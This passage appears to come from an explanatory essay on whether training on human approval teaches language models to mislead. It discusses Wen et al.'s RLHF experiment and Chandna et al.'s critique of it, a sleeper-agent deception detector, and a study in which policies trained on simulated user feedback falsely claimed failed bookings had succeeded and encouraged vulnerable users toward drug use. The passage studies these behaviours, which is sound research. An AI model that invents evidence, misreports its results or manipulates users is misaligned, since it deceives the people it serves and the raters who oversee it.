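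Tone may sway experts too, so it is best to audit them with planted errors, which are known in advance and don't depend on anyone's judgment. An auditor can also give experts a neutrally worded list of an answer's factual claims, so that they check the claims without seeing the original tone. This works for facts but is less useful for judging whether an answer is tactful or appropriately cautious, because tone is then part of what the expert has to assess.

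Another objection is that experts and crowdworkers may want different things. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, which is hard to explain by mistakes alone. When the Skywork researchers had language models relabel verified pairs with human guidance, the new labels matched the verified ones in 87% of objective cases and 77% of subjective ones. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimate that most annotators strongly prefer lists, but 18% prefer paragraphs. A method that assumes one true preference would tend to treat that minority as unreliable, mistaking a difference in taste for an error.

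An audit can measure how often experts disagree among themselves and treat only the additional disagreement with crowdworkers as possible error. It can also limit corrections to claims that someone can check, and let users differ on the rest. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate preference for paragraphs or lists to each annotator, which slightly improved their predictions. The developer still has to decide what counts as taste. Arena's voters may have regarded a refusal as a matter of taste, but the researchers treated their votes as mistakes.

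Planted errors may not resemble the ones raters actually face. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people checked 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers and judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the sentences around them. Generated errors can also be too neat. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 84% of the artificial submissions for human work and found their mistakes more plausible than real students'. But the artificial mistakes were mostly clean, single faults, while real students made messier ones. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs also differed from natural ones, and CriticGPT learned to overlook kinds of error that contractors had rarely planted.

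Optimisation makes the mismatch worse because it favours errors that raters miss. Suppose half of a policy's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and raters miss 10% of the obvious ones and 90% of the subtle ones. A planted-error test with the same mixture would give a miss rate of 50%. If training then keeps errors in proportion to how often raters miss them, 90% of the remaining errors will be subtle, and raters will miss 82% of all remaining errors, far more than the test estimated.

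McAleese and colleagues partly addressed this by asking contractors to plant bugs that a critic missed at least once in three attempts, and by updating the critic during the project. This made the bugs harder to find, though they still weren't the ones a trained policy would produce. They also ran a test without planted bugs. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming problems, used automated tests to find one that passed and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, and the critics didn't help significantly. An auditor could build the same kind of pairs from a policy's answers before and after training, which would be close to Wen and colleagues' test of raters on optimised answers.

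## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead? A disputed experiment

Wen and colleagues had people judge a language model's answers from before and after RLHF. The raters approved more of the answers from after RLHF, although hardly any more were correct, and they accepted wrong answers much more often. This looked like direct evidence that ordinary training teaches a model to mislead its judges. Other researchers later examined the code and found that the reward model had scored answers about stories without receiving the stories.

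### Two tasks with known answers

The first task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The policy chooses between the correct answer, which careful readers had determined beforehand, and a tempting wrong one, then argues for its choice. In the second task, the policy writes a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS collection. The program counts as correct if it passes every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

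The researchers trained policies against three different rewards:

- For QuALITY, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and the arguments for them.
- Also for QuALITY, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- For APPS, a fixed rule gave a program 1 point if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

The APPS rule imitates what raters do. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Actual correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

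The policies were small, with 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, the raters were 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, and reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

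### More approval without more accuracy

These are the results for 250 questions per task, with the change in approval in percentage points:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before | Raters' error rate, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
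| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programs. With the task-specific reward, the raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing.

The last two columns cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 per task. If the verdicts are independent, the 95% interval is about 11 to 38 points for the first increase and 5 to 32 for the second. The programming result also depends on only ten raters, though nine of them made more errors after the policy was trained. Carelessness doesn't explain the errors, since the QuALITY raters used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programming raters spent slightly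 longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540).

As a check, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on correctness. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### How the wrong answers convinced people

On QuALITY, the policy invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions became more convincing. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained policy also selectively quoted real sentences, which a rater who looked them up would find in the passage. Its arguments were more consistent too. Before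 training, it sometimes argued for one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed.

The trained policy's wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote. On one problem, its program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before training failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. This pattern follows fairly directly from rewarding programs for passing easy tests.

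The programs also became harder to read, with more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job). Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The reward didn't measure readability, so something else in the training must have caused this change.

### A detector that worked only on deliberate deception

If raters can't recognise a misleading answer, a developer might look for signs of deception in the policy's activations. Researchers at Anthropic had built such a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. They computed a direction, as Fein and colleagues did for hedging, by taking the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was a helpful AI. The detector scores a new answer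 by how far its activations extend along that direction.

This detector had an AUC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent, so it almost always ranked a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple projection with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. The detector still did hardly better than chance on the policy they had trained.

One possible explanation is that the two models differ in what they represent internally. The sleeper agent writes bad code in response to a trigger, so its activations can reflect the presence of that trigger. A policy that has learned to write programs likely to pass a few tests may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong. If so, detectors might still catch a model that internally represents its answer as false. But the result does show that success on planted deception is weak evidence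 that a detector will catch misleading answers that arise in training.

### What the models never received

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) first reran the QuALITY training with the general reward model, intending to build on it. They found the same pattern, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies hardly answered the questions, since each chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases before RLHF.

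The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it classified about 86–88% of the shortened versions as lacking enough information to settle the answer. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story.

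The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the policy could increase its reward only by making its arguments sound better. Chandna and colleagues consider these flaws bugs that the paper doesn't mention. A table in the paper's appendix does leave the story out of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received the opening of each story, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

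They then trained a policy with the full story available to both models. For the policy, they used Llama 3.1 8B instead of Llama 2, which can't process such long texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original chose first and argued afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it fell from about 52% to 50%.

In another run, the researchers kept the newer model and the new prompts but shortened the stories for the policy and withheld them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the fall in the original experiment must have depended partly on the older model or its prompts. The researchers didn't test those two separately.

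Some of the improvement may also have come from learning the required format. The training curves start at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and early in training the policy often ran out of space before giving an answer.

### What the critics did not repeat

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they didn't retrain a policy with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task. Each corrected run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, which was a lot for an academic budget. They found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. The token limit might explain why the programs became denser and harder to read, but they don't expect such flaws to account for most of the programming result.

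The human study is the most important omission, because a policy can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run, and approval of wrong answers rises from 41% to 65%, as in the original. The share of all answers that are wrong but approved would fall from 21% to 18%, compared with 11% if the errors had become no more convincing. Chandna and colleagues argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can mislead people, and they saw no sign of such exploitation in the corrected run. But they looked for rising reward with falling accuracy, a pattern that would not appear if the policy improved in both accuracy and persuasion.

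### Whether real raters are as uninformed

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's flaws were part of the design. They had withheld the story to imitate human raters, who don't have time to check a long source for every answer. They pointed out that the judges in earlier experiments on debate couldn't read the whole story either, and that much reinforcement learning software shortens long texts. They had not designed any prompt or reward to encourage deception.

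Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in those debate experiments had other help, such as a tool that checked whether a quotation appeared in the story. Wen and colleagues' raters could search the passage for a quotation, but their reward model could not check anything.

The reply justifies withholding the story from the reward model better than it justifies shortening it for the policy. People do judge answers about documents they haven't read. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a long contract usually wants to avoid reading it and will probably rate the summary by how sensible it sounds. But a rater's lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the contract from the chatbot.

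The raters' verdicts still count as evidence, because nothing in the critique suggests that Wen and colleagues measured them wrongly. A reward model with no access to the story rewarded arguments that sounded right, and those arguments then convinced people who had the story but little time to read it. It is unknown how often this happens in ordinary training, where the policy usually has access to the source and the reward model often does too.

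Today's models are also much more capable than the ones in this experiment, which may make them better at finding the right answer but also better at defending a wrong one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had leading AI models and elite competitive debaters try to change people's views on British policy questions. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated only weakly (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The models were told to persuade, so the study measures what they can do, not what RLHF leads them to do. Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later, but a rater records a preference within minutes, so even a temporary effect could influence it.

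### Giving the reward model the evidence

An uninformed reward model can favour misleading answers even if its raters are unbiased. Suppose it learns from 100 right and 100 wrong answers about stories it can't read, and 80 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones quote the story. Without the stories, its best estimate is that an answer with a quotation is right 67% of the time (80 out of 120) and one without is right 25% of the time (20 out of 80). A policy trained against these estimates will learn to include a quotation in every answer, inventing one where necessary, so right and wrong answers will both score 67%.

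A developer could remove the effect of quotations with the methods that work on length. Both kinds of answer would then score 50%. Training would no longer reward the policy for inventing quotations, but the reward model still couldn't score the right answer higher, and it would lose a feature that correlated with correctness in its training data. A simple program that searches the story for the quoted words would flag invented quotations but not genuine ones. To detect selective quotation, the reward model would need to read the whole story.

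Giving the reward model the evidence may therefore help more than removing a stylistic feature. The corrected QuALITY run supports this, as does the original check in which policies were trained directly on correctness. Neither is a clean test, though. Chandna and colleagues gave the story to both the policy and the reward model, so the improvement can't be credited to the reward model alone. Nobody has compared this remedy with a correction for style on the same task.

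Judges may also fail to use the evidence they have. Wen and colleagues' raters had the story and still approved more than 40% of the wrong answers before any RLHF. The crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive answers could have looked up the facts. A reward model has an advantage over a rater with three minutes because it can read a 5,000-token story for every answer. But if it learns from that rater's judgments, it may learn to ignore the story where the rater did. For some questions, such as whether to leave a job, there may be no text to give the reward model.

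### When the rater is the user

Chandna and colleagues limit their doubts to training on paid annotators' judgements. They accept that training on users' feedback has already led released products to mislead people, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how user ratings can reward flattery. Carroll had already studied this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small policies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

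In one setting, a user asks an assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Like the reward model without the story, these users were rating an answer they couldn't check, and a booking record would have shown them that it was false. In another setting, users tell a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and give it high ratings for encouraging them. More evidence might not change those ratings, because the users already know what they are asking for.

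The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting reward harmful encouragement. The policy learned to encourage those users and still gave appropriate advice to the rest. In theory, RLHF should produce this result, because the optimal policy for each prompt depends only on the rewards for answers to that prompt. If a prompt reveals that the user is easily led, good ratings from other users do not discourage the harmful answer.

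Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because a policy usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can only learn to exploit weaknesses that are common among annotators. Williams and colleagues simulated the users in this study and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what training does when such users exist, but not how many there are.

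Behaviour aimed at 2% of users is also hard to find. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no affected users. The policy trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the model it started from on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip when the booking tool failed, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users still gave worse ratings to an assistant that admitted the error.
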